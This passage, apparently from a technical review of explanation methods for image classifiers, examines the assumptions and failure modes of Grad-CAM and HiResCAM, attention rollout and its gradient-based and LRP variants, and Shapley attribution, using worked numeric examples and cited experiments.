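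An experiment in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) indicates that Grad-CAM can highlight unused regions because it averages gradients over all locations. Rao and colleagues arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, with the same class at the top left and bottom right. Each photograph went through the convolutional layers separately and had its own class scores, so the bottom right photograph couldn't affect the top left one's score. Grad-CAM still highlighted both when explaining that score. HiResCAM, which multiplies responses by gradients at each location, attributed nothing to the disconnected photographs. The networks included ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, but they had been modified to pool each photograph separately instead of pooling over the whole grid. Without that change, the gradients would have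 been the same at every location.

The averaging error therefore matters mainly where the gradient varies across a feature map. The gradient varies this way in VGG, in vision transformers that read the class from a class token, and in the earlier layers of any network, including ResNet. It also varies in face recognition networks, which usually keep every location of the last feature maps separate instead of pooling them, according to *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026).

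### Which pixels a cell depends on

For ResNet, then, Grad-CAM is accurate about the cells of the last feature maps, apart from the clipping. When we show the result over a photograph, we also assume that each cell reflects the pixels beneath it.

A cell's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect that cell. With two layers of filters, each three positions wide, the receptive field is five pixels wide, or seven if the first filter moves two pixels at a time. Deep networks have much wider receptive fields. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, even a corner cell of ResNet-50 can depend on every pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the worst case, in which the pixel responsible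 for a prediction affects the score through a distant cell and the heatmap doesn't mark that pixel at all.

Most of a receptive field has little influence, however. In the example with two three-wide filters, the middle pixel reaches the cell by three routes, its neighbours by two each, and the outermost pixels by one each. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in simplified networks the influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. In a network for street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the part with noticeable influence was only about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 after. The objection is therefore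 weaker than the calculated sizes suggest, but it still holds, because neighbouring cells in that network were only 16 pixels apart and each one depended on an area far wider than its own square.

Zhang and Günther tested the assumption on individual cells. They gradually altered a photograph until the responses at one cell of a 7 × 7 grid approached zero, then recorded which pixels had changed most. For a photograph of a bear in ResNet-101, some cells depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In a face recognition network with 34 layers, the cells matched the areas beneath them fairly well. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face instead. They conclude that heatmaps of this family are unreliable for deep networks. They illustrate this with only one photograph of each kind, and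 the pixels that are easiest to change aren't necessarily the ones that produced the response. Still, a few clear exceptions are enough to show that the assumption doesn't hold in general.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes drawing each cell's value as a blurred spot the size of the image area that influences it, which better shows how uncertain the location is. This wouldn't help with the deep face networks, though, because the influential pixels weren't centred on the cell. The problem may be worse in transformers with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often peaked away from the object in these models.

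### Coarse grids and missing minus signs

The last feature maps of ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 cells, each standing for a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose one cell has the value 1 and the rest have 0. Smooth enlargement turns that cell into a bump 64 pixels wide and 64 high, four times the area of the original square, so some of the heat lies over cells whose value is 0. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, also warn that enlargement adds artefacts and hides fine detail, such as the irregular edge of a mole that a dermatologist needs to examine.

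Earlier layers have finer grids, often 56 × 56, but their heatmaps are noisier and less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located a cat and a dog correctly when applied to the last group of layers in a 200-layer ResNet, but failed when applied to earlier groups. Rao and colleagues found that in seven networks, Grad-CAM located objects poorly except near the final layer. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover earlier layers, so a user who uses them to get a sharper heatmap loses the proof that it is accurate. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) combines several layers in an attempt to get both detail and class specificity, and reports better localisation of small objects.

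In its usual form, HiResCAM also hides evidence against the class, because Draelos and Carin apply the same clipping as Grad-CAM before display. In the four-cell example, the bottom left cell appears as zero whether its weight is −2 or 0, so a viewer can't tell whether it lowered the score by 4 or had no effect. Showing negative values in a second colour would solve this, except where positive and negative evidence cancel at the same location.

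### When the gradient vanishes

Skipping the averaging doesn't help when the gradients are misleading. In the photograph with two views of a dog, the score had reached a ceiling, so the gradient was zero for both views. Ordinary network layers can produce such a ceiling, since min(*x*, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). If the ceiling comes after the layer that the heatmap uses, both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce blank heatmaps, although the two views together account for the whole score.

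This effect is called saturation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, lists it among Grad-CAM's limitations, and *Feature Activation Map* (2023) argues that it becomes worse in deeper networks. The number of layers after the chosen one probably matters more than the total depth. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, the gradient depends only on the final weights, so it can't fade, however deep the network is. A uniformly small gradient isn't a problem either, because rescaling the heatmap restores its brightness. The heatmap becomes misleading when some features have reached a ceiling and others haven't, because those features disappear from it and the rest look more important than they are.

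*MetaCAM* (2023) describes two alternatives that avoid gradients. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the photograph and runs the network on the result. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how far the class score falls. Both still give each map a single weight for all locations, which is why they marked the dead zone about as strongly as Grad-CAM did. Ablation-CAM can also fail because of saturation. If the two views of the dog activate separate feature maps, setting either map to zero leaves the score at 10, so both maps get a weight of zero.

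## How attention rollout is computed and where it fails

Attention rollout makes a heatmap for a transformer from its attention weights alone. It uses no gradients, so it isn't affected by the gradient saturation that can leave a Grad-CAM heatmap blank. Abnar and Zuidema designed it for language models (*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, 2020) because they found the attention weights of a single late layer hard to interpret. By then, each token contains information from many others. Rollout is meant to trace that information back to the original words or, in a vision transformer, the original patches.

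### The rollout rule

The rows of attention weights in one head form its attention matrix, with one row and one column per token. Rollout takes four steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer, which gives one matrix *M*ₗ for layer *l*.
2. Mix it half and half with the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: *N*ₗ = ½*M*ₗ + ½*I*.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, with the last layer on the left. For 12 layers, *R* = *N*₁₂ × … × *N*₂ × *N*₁.
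4. Take the class token's row of *R*, drop the class token's own entry, arrange the rest in the patch grid and enlarge it to the size of the image.

The identity matrix *I* represents the skip connection, which carries a token's existing content through a layer unchanged. If *X* is the tokens' content, and we ignore everything in the layer except attention and the skip connection, the result is *X* + *MX* = (*I* + *M*)*X*. Each row of *I* + *M* adds up to 2, so we halve it to make the total 1 and read the row as a set of shares. Some papers, including the one by Chefer and colleagues, leave out the halving. With 12 layers, that makes every entry 2¹² times larger, but rescaling the heatmap cancels the difference.

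The multiplication in step 3 adds up the weights of all the routes by which content can travel through the layers from a patch to the class token. Each route's weight is the product of the shares along it. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, sort the routes by how often they use attention. At each layer, a route uses either attention or the skip connection, so 12 layers give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and the half-and-half rule weights them equally. The 12 combinations that use attention exactly once supply 0.3% of the total weight, while the 924 that use it six times supply 23%. Rollout therefore describes a network in which most content moves several times before it reaches the class token.

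### A three-token example

Suppose a transformer has two layers, one head per layer, and three tokens: the class token and two patches, p1 and p2. Each row below lists the shares drawn from the class token, p1 and p2, in that order.

| Token | Layer 1 attention | Mixed with identity | Layer 2 attention | Mixed with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | (0, ½, ½) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
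| p1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| p2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

In layer 2 the class token attends only to p1, so a heatmap of the last layer's raw attention gives p1 everything and p2 nothing. But p1 had drawn on p2 in layer 1, so some of what the class token gets from p1 started out in p2. Rollout takes this into account. After mixing, the class token's row in layer 2 is half the class token and half p1, so its row in the product is

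0.5 × (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) + 0.5 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.25, 0.375, 0.375)

The two patches get equal shares. For p2, 0.125 comes from the class token's attention to p2 in layer 1, and 0.25 comes through p1.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same mixed weights as the capacities of pipes. It computes the maximum flow between the class token and each input token separately. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route. In the example, p2 can supply 0.25 through the class token and 0.5 through p1, for a total of 0.75. The total for p1 is also 0.75, and the class token's own flow is 0.5. These values add up to 2, so they aren't shares of a whole.

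Attention flow is much slower than rollout. For *d* layers and *n* tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say computing time grows with *dn*² for rollout and with *d*²*n*⁴ for flow. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, these are about 470,000 and 220 billion. Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments because of its computing time.

### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on text. They trained a transformer with six layers to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and ranked the words by how much the probability of the right answer changed. Then they compared this ranking with the rankings from attention, over 2,000 sentences.

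| Rank correlation with word removal | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and raw attention only 0.29, but raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69. The result mainly confirms that late attention weights are a poor guide to the input, and that tracing them back recovers about as much information as raw attention in the first layer provides.

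Rollout's advantage over raw attention almost disappeared in a larger model, the language model DistilBERT. Abnar and Zuidema used it to classify the sentiment of 100 sentences and compared attention with the gradients of the inputs. In the last layer, the correlation with the gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They ran no tests on images.

### What the attention weights leave out

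An attention weight sets how much of one token's value vector a head passes to another token. The head computes this vector, a list of numbers, from the first token's content with a learned matrix.

Suppose that p2's value vector in layer 1 is zero. Then neither the class token nor p1 receives anything from p2 in that layer. In layer 2 the class token draws only on p1, so none of p2's content reaches it. Rollout still gives p2 a share of 0.375, because the attention weights are the same as before.

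p2 could still affect the class score indirectly. It takes up half of the class token's attention in layer 1, and if we masked it, that half would go to p1. The class token would then receive all of p1's value vector instead of half. The 0.375 doesn't measure this effect, which depends on p1's value vector and on everything that happens afterwards.

The fixed half for the skip connection is also an assumption, and in the example it decides which patch comes out ahead. If the skip connection really supplies a share *s* in both layers, and attention supplies 1 − *s*, the class token's row gives

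p1: 1.5 × *s*(1 − *s*)

p2: 0.5 × *s*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)²

At *s* = 0.5, p1 and p2 both get 0.375. At *s* = 0.8, p1 gets 0.24 and p2 gets 0.12, so p1 is twice as bright. At *s* = 0.2, p1 still gets 0.24 but p2 gets 0.72. In a trained network, the balance depends on the size of the gathered content relative to what the token already held, and this ratio can differ between tokens and layers. Some networks also learn the balance directly. For example, DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labels, multiplies what each layer adds by learned factors.

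Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found that rollout wrongly predicts nearly interchangeable tokens in DINOv2-L, a 24-layer network. Rola averaged the rollout matrices for 512 photographs and measured how far any two rows differed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The largest difference was 0.0022. If each layer only mixed tokens by attention and kept a fixed half of each, every token would end up with nearly the same mixture of the image. But DINOv2's patch tokens can be used to outline objects and estimate the depth of each pixel, which would be impossible if they were interchangeable. The parts of the network that rollout omits must keep the tokens distinct, though Rola doesn't establish which ones do.

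Averaging over photographs makes the rows more alike, so the rows for a single photograph may differ more. Rola calculates that the difference for single photographs is at most 0.065 on average, which is still small. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua prove in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) that when this difference is small, every row is close to the average of all the rows. The class token's heatmap would then look much like the heatmap of any patch, including a patch of sky.

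Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, but averaging assumes that all heads matter equally. If one head out of 12 gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and the others give it nothing, the average is 0.05, whether that head writes a large value vector that determines the classification or a tiny one that has no effect on later layers.

Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention. Liang and colleagues point out that these layers don't move content between tokens, which is a fair reason to omit them from a description of routes, but they can still amplify or erase what a token has received. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns instead of learned ones. The paper treats this as a sign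 that much of a model's predictive power lies in the value vectors and later layers.

### One heatmap for every class

Rollout stops at the final class token, before the network applies each class's weights to it. A photograph of a cat and a dog therefore gets the same heatmap for "cat", "dog" and "airliner", so rollout can't show why the classifier preferred "cat" to "dog".

Rollout also can't show evidence against a class, because attention weights and their products are never negative. If the dog's head lowers the cat score but the class token draws heavily on that patch, the patch will be bright, and a viewer who takes the heatmap as an explanation of "cat" will count it as support. Chefer and colleagues also note that two contributions that cancel in the network can add up to a high value in rollout. Grad-CAM in its usual form hides negative evidence too, but only because it sets negative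 values to zero at the last step.

### Tokens that collect attention

Rollout heatmaps often have bright spots in empty parts of the background. *Attention Guided CAM* attributes these spots to softmax, which turns a head's raw scores into attention weights that add up to one. Softmax exaggerates large scores, and similar-looking background patches tend to have high scores for each other, so a single point in a plain area can receive much of the weight.

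In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found a deeper cause, which was a small share of outlier patch tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had final values about ten times as large as the rest. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as uniform background. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them, and only after a third of training.

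Darcet and colleagues then tested what information the outliers contained. A simple classifier identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from a normal token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but much better for classifying the whole image. A classifier for car models that was given a single token was right 85.2% of the time with an outlier and 10.8% of the time with a normal token. The network had apparently stopped using these patches to represent the background and was storing information about the whole photograph there.

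If the class token attends to such an outlier patch, it may well be drawing on useful information, but that information describes the whole photograph, not the spot where the heatmap is bright. Rollout can in principle trace the information back through the earlier layers to other patches. But it also assumes that the outlier keeps half of its own content in every layer, although the tests suggest that the network discards much of that content. In each layer where many tokens attend to the outlier, rollout returns more of the weight to it.

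To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues gave the network extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and are not used in the output. They trained three kinds of vision transformer with four registers each, and the outliers disappeared from the patches. Classification accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. On one dataset, the score of a method that finds objects from the network's features rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Registers give the network somewhere else to store global information, which makes attention maps cleaner. Anyone computing rollout can drop the registers' entries along with the class token's.

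Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows how to move the outliers without it. The paper traces them to a small set of neurons, which it calls register neurons. Activating these neurons at other positions can move the outliers anywhere in the image, or onto an extra token outside it. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) cites results in which such tokens were competitive with the class token for recognising ImageNet classes, so they contain more than noise.

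It is less clear how many models have the problem. Darcet and colleagues picked their cutoff for outliers by hand. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which compares several architectures, counts the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. This makes models easier to compare, but it labels some tokens as outliers in any model, even one whose tokens all have similar values.

The effect can dominate the rollout in language models, where Liang and colleagues found that nearly all of the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, so rollouts for different texts looked alike. They attribute this to attention weights having to add up to one, which means a token's attention must go somewhere even when no further information from the other tokens is useful. Maps built only from routes with one attention step were less affected than full rollout.

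### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer and colleagues kept the multiplication across layers but changed what goes into it. For a chosen class, their method computes two numbers for each attention weight. One is the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. The other is its relevance, a share of the class output that the method passes backwards through the network layer by layer. It multiplies the two, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, and adds the identity matrix:

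*C*ₗ = *I* + average over heads of max(0, gradient × relevance)

It then multiplies the matrices *C*ₗ across the layers and takes the class token's row, as in rollout. A later version, GAE, uses the attention weight in place of the relevance.

The gradient deals with several of rollout's problems. It depends on the class, gives more influence to heads that affect the score, and accounts for value vectors. If p2's value vector is zero, a small change in the attention weight on p2 adds nothing to the output, so the gradient is zero and p2's entries in that layer disappear. But the method still discards evidence against the class, and it reintroduces saturation. For the photograph with two views of a dog, all these gradients would be zero.

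Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that multiplying attention weights across layers no longer makes sense once each weight has been multiplied by its gradient. Plain attention weights are shares, and the product of two shares is also a share. The gradient-weighted values are estimated contributions to the class score, and the product of two contributions has no clear meaning. If the network predicted a length in metres, that product would be in square metres, and the method would add it to values in metres.

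To find out why GAE works, Cui and Fan then computed the gradient-weighted attention of a standard vision transformer for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The 2.3 billion values had a mean of about 0.00002. Products of such small numbers are almost zero, so nearly all of the heatmap comes from adding up the layers' gradient-weighted attention. When they dropped the products and removed patches in the order given by the remaining sum, the results were nearly identical to GAE's. In a toy network with large inputs, however, the products dominated.

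The sum contains only the class token's direct attention to each patch, so it leaves out indirect routes, such as the one from p2 to the class token through p1. Rollout was invented to include these routes. An experiment by Chefer and colleagues suggests that leaving them out makes little difference in practice. When they used only the last layer of their own method, its accuracy at outlining objects fell only from 79.70% to 78.32%. However, a heatmap that outlines objects well may still not be faithful to what the classifier used.

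### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and, unlike attention rollout, doesn't multiply attention matrices across layers. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, LRP methods start with the class score and divide it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, and are designed to keep the total the same. In an ordinary linear layer, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the output.

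Attention is harder because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. Suppose the class token attends equally to p1 and p2, whose values are 8 and 0. The output is ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4. If its relevance is also 4, p1's value and the attention weight on p1 each get 2, while p2's value and weight get 0.

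The relevance of the attention weights then passes back through softmax. If *z* is the raw score behind an attention weight *a*, and *r* is the relevance of that weight, the raw score receives

*z* × (*r* − *a* × sum of *r* over the row)

With both raw scores equal to 1, p1's score gets 1 × (2 − ½ × 2) = 1 and p2's score gets 1 × (0 − ½ × 2) = −1. The second result is negative because p2 contributed no content but took attention away from p1. Rollout would give the two patches equal positive weights in this layer.

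With an equal split, the attributions depend on the order of the calculation, even when the function is the same. You et al. show this with the function *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, which gives 24 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4. A network that multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂ and then by *x*₃ assigns the inputs 6, 6 and 12. A network that starts with *x*₂ and *x*₃ assigns them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks.

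You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, a simpler method that treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. In BERT, a language model that they trained to classify reviews, CP-LRP's scores matched the effect of removing one word at a time more closely than AttnLRP's did, and most of the improvement came from the middle and late layers. AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that removed or added many words in order of importance. The more faithful method therefore depends on the test, and neither result establishes which is more faithful for images.

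### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods change one or two of rollout's assumptions. *GMAR* (2025) replaces the plain average of the heads with a weighted one, in which a head counts for more if the predicted class's score has larger gradients with respect to that head's attention weights. It uses only the size of the gradients, so a head that strongly lowers the score counts as much as one that strongly raises it. On small ImageNet-style photographs, its deletion score (lower is better) was about 10.6, compared with 12.2 for rollout and 10.1 for Grad-CAM.

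*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) multiplies attention by its gradient, weights the heads in a similar way, and adds the layers together instead of multiplying them, because repeated multiplication makes the values fade. This fits what Cui and Fan found about GAE. FocusViT also skips the early layers, treating them as noisy, and chooses the starting layer by maximising a score from removing or adding pixels on a separate set of images, so good results on similar tests are partly due to this tuning. Its reported faithfulness correlation was higher than rollout's on all five datasets, but ranged only from 0.03 to 0.16.

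Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, keep the heads separate throughout the network. They multiply the matrices of head 1 across all the layers, do the same for every other head, and keep only the unusually high values in each result. This gives cleaner heatmaps that match people's gaze better. But head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next, because each layer combines the outputs of all its heads. Abnar and Zuidema had warned about this, so to examine a single head, they used its matrix for that layer only and combined all the heads in the layers below.

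The fixed weight of one half for the skip connection has been studied less. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces it with a split that depends on the image and on how much each of the two paths contributes. This change seems sensible, since the choice between p1 and p2 in the example depended on the fixed weight.

### Transformers with no class-token row

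Step 4 of rollout needs a class token and a full attention matrix in every layer, and many transformers lack one or the other. For models that average their final patch tokens, the simple remedy is to average all the rows of *R*. Biccari and colleagues do the equivalent in a model for medical tables by adding up each column of *R*.

Rollout is more difficult to apply to Swin, a widely used vision transformer. Swin's tokens attend only to others in the same small window, and the network merges neighbouring patches between stages, so the attention matrices of different stages don't have the same size. It also has no class token. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to a standard vision transformer but not to Swin-Tiny. Models with linear attention omit softmax and can multiply the keys (the vectors that a head normally compares to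 set its attention weights) and values first. They don't need to compute a matrix of attention weights, so rollout can't be applied unless someone reconstructs that matrix.

### Routing or explanation

Before rollout existed, researchers disputed whether attention explains anything, a debate Ayyar and colleagues summarise. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights aren't faithful explanations, since shuffling them often leaves a model's prediction unchanged. Others replied that attention can be one explanation of a model's behaviour without being the only one. This is reasonable as long as one says what attention explains. Rollout is usually said to explain routing, meaning which tokens could have passed content to which others.

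Abnar and Zuidema presented rollout as a tool for visualisation and debugging, and warned readers to interpret its weights with caution because it rests on many simplifying assumptions. Biccari and colleagues defend it as a diagnostic of how attention spreads content, and say it is neither a causal explanation nor a faithful attribution for the whole network. On this view, the 0.375 for p2 is correct even when p2's value vector is zero, because rollout counts the attention given to p2 whether or not p2 contributes any content.

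A rollout heatmap would be the same whichever class had won, so it can't be a property of the decision between classes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* therefore goes too far when it calls the result "a first-order property of the decision itself". The paper is right that rollout stays closer to the model's own computation than gradient methods do, because rollout reads the matrices that produced the prediction.

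*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trains a vision transformer to acquire human attention biases, using rollout instead of last-layer attention because rollout follows content through all the layers. Such training can make the heatmaps more plausible, but it acts directly on the attention weights. A network could in principle meet the training objective by attending to the expected patches while their value vectors contribute very little.

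## How Shapley attribution is defined and computed for images

Shapley attribution divides a classifier's output among the regions of a photograph. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Unlike Grad-CAM and attention rollout, Shapley attribution uses nothing from inside the classifier.

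### The definition

Shapley attribution uses game theory, treating the *n* regions of a photograph as players. The value function *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only the regions in the set *S* are visible. Suppose the regions are added to an empty image one at a time. A region's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all *n*! possible orders.

A region's gain depends on which regions joined before it, but not on the order in which they did so. If the set *S* joined first, there are |*S*|! ways to arrange its members and (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange the regions that follow. The Shapley value of region *i* is therefore

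φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output for the whole image minus the output for the empty one.
- Symmetry: two regions that add the same amount to every set of other regions get the same value.
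- Null player: a region that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each region's value is the sum of its values under those two.

The proof starts with a value function that equals 1 when every region in some set *T* is present and 0 otherwise. Regions outside *T* never change the output, so they get zero. The regions in *T* are interchangeable and their values must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|*T*|. Any value function that is zero for the empty image is a weighted sum of these functions, so linearity determines all the values.

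This argument applies the four properties to every possible value function, although a person explaining a photograph has only one. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that it is enough to apply them to a much smaller family, made up of the value function itself, its restrictions to subsets of the regions, and the sums and differences of these.

The Shapley value is unique only once the value function is fixed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known framework for applying Shapley values to machine learning. Its uniqueness theorem assumes a fixed rule for what the classifier receives when regions are absent. Blacking out absent regions and blurring them define different value functions, so they may produce different heatmaps, both of which have all four properties.

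### An ear or a tail

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "cat" if an ear or a tail is visible, and 0 otherwise. The photograph has three regions: an ear, a tail and the background. We can reveal them one at a time in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Gain from ear | Gain from tail | Gain from background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, tail, background | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear, background, tail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
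| Tail, ear, background | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tail, background, ear | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Background, ear, tail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, tail, ear | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ | 0 |

In each order, the ear or the tail gets all the credit, whichever comes first, and each comes first in half of the orders. Removing one region at a time from the complete photograph would give all three regions a credit of 0, as it did for the two views of a dog. Shapley attribution avoids this because it also measures what the ear adds when the tail is missing.

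### What an image leaves open

Applying the formula to a photograph requires three choices: what the players are, which output to explain, and how to represent absent regions.

The players are usually the square patches of a vision transformer or superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Treating each pixel as a player would give a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels 50,176 players. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a shift from pixels towards meaningful units such as whole objects. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025), for example, divides a photograph into objects and masks different combinations of them.

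For the same classifier, the grouping affects the values even of regions it leaves unchanged. Suppose we cut the ear in two. If either half is still enough for "cat", there are three interchangeable regions, and the tail's value falls from ½ to ⅓. If both halves are needed, the tail's value rises to ⅔ and each half gets ⅙.

The output can be the class score, as in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), or the probability, as in Covert and colleagues' work on vision transformers. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) uses the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability. PixelSHAP explains models that answer in text, so its value function measures the similarity between the model's answers for the masked and original images.

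Suppose the log-odds are −4 for an empty image, region A always adds 6 and region B always adds 3. On the log-odds scale, their Shapley values are 6 and 3. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02 with neither region, 0.88 with A, 0.27 with B and 0.99 with both, so on the probability scale the Shapley values are about 0.79 and 0.18. A now appears more than four times as important as B, instead of twice as important, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

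The third choice is the removal method. Lundberg and Lee define the ideal output for a partly hidden image as the classifier's average output over all images that match the visible part. Nobody can compute this average for photographs, so they give two simplifications. The first assumes that the hidden and visible regions are statistically independent, which allows the hidden region to be filled with content from randomly chosen images and the outputs averaged. The second also assumes that the classifier is linear, which allows the hidden region to be filled with average pixel values and the classifier run only once. Neither assumption holds for photographs and neural networks, so the error of both approximations is unknown.

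### Sampling orders

Each region is either present or absent, so *n* regions have 2ⁿ subsets. A four-by-four grid has 65,536 subsets, and a computer can evaluate them all. The 196 patches of a standard vision transformer have about 10⁵⁹, which is too many to evaluate, so any Shapley heatmap at that resolution is an estimate.

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly:

1. Put the regions in a random order.
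2. Run the classifier with every region absent.
3. Restore the regions one at a time in that order, run the classifier after each step, and record the change in output.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the changes for each region.

One order of 196 patches takes 197 runs of the classifier. The changes within an order add up to the output for the whole image minus the output for the empty one, so the estimates satisfy efficiency after a single order. The individual values need many more orders to become accurate. In the cat example, the ear's gain is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the typical error after *m* orders is 0.5/√*m*. Reducing this to 0.05 takes 100 orders, which is nearly 20,000 runs with 196 patches, and halving the error again takes four times as many.

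Shapley values are easier to estimate when there are fewer players. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which explains models that control robots, tested permutation sampling on simulated games small enough for exact calculation. With 128 sampled orders, the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.89.

PixelSHAP first masks each object on its own, then samples combinations. It justifies this with earlier work in which masking one item at a time reached a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. That figure can't hold for every image, because masking one region at a time gives zero for both the ear and the tail.

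### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the values together by regression. It approximates the classifier's output for any subset by starting from the output for the empty image and adding one number for each region present:

*v*(*S*) ≈ *v*(empty) + Σ φᵢ over the regions in *S*

Usually no set of numbers fits every subset. KernelSHAP looks for the numbers with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, and requires the fit to be exact for the empty image and the whole image. For every other subset the weight is

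*w*(*S*) = (*n* − 1) / [*C* × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|)]

where *C* is the number of subsets of the same size as *S*. With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. LIME, the older method that also switches regions off in many combinations, fits the same kind of sum, but its weights are a rule of thumb and don't give Shapley values.

In the cat example, the six subsets other than the empty and whole images all have a weight of ⅓. Let *e*, *t* and *b* be the numbers for the ear, the tail and the background, with *e* + *t* + *b* = 1. With only the ear visible, the output is 1 and the fit is *e*, so the squared error is (1 − *e*)². With only the tail and background visible, the output is 1 and the fit is *t* + *b*, or 1 − *e*, so the squared error is *e*². Adding up all six gives

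(1 − *e*)² + *e*² + (1 − *t*)² + *t*² + 2*b*²

This is smallest at *e* = *t* = ½ and *b* = 0, the same values as before.

With more regions, KernelSHAP runs the classifier on a random sample of subsets and estimates the Shapley values by a weighted fit to the outputs. The weighting favours subsets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With 196 patches, the single-patch subsets have about 49 times the total weight of the 98-patch subsets, even though there are vastly more 98-patch subsets.

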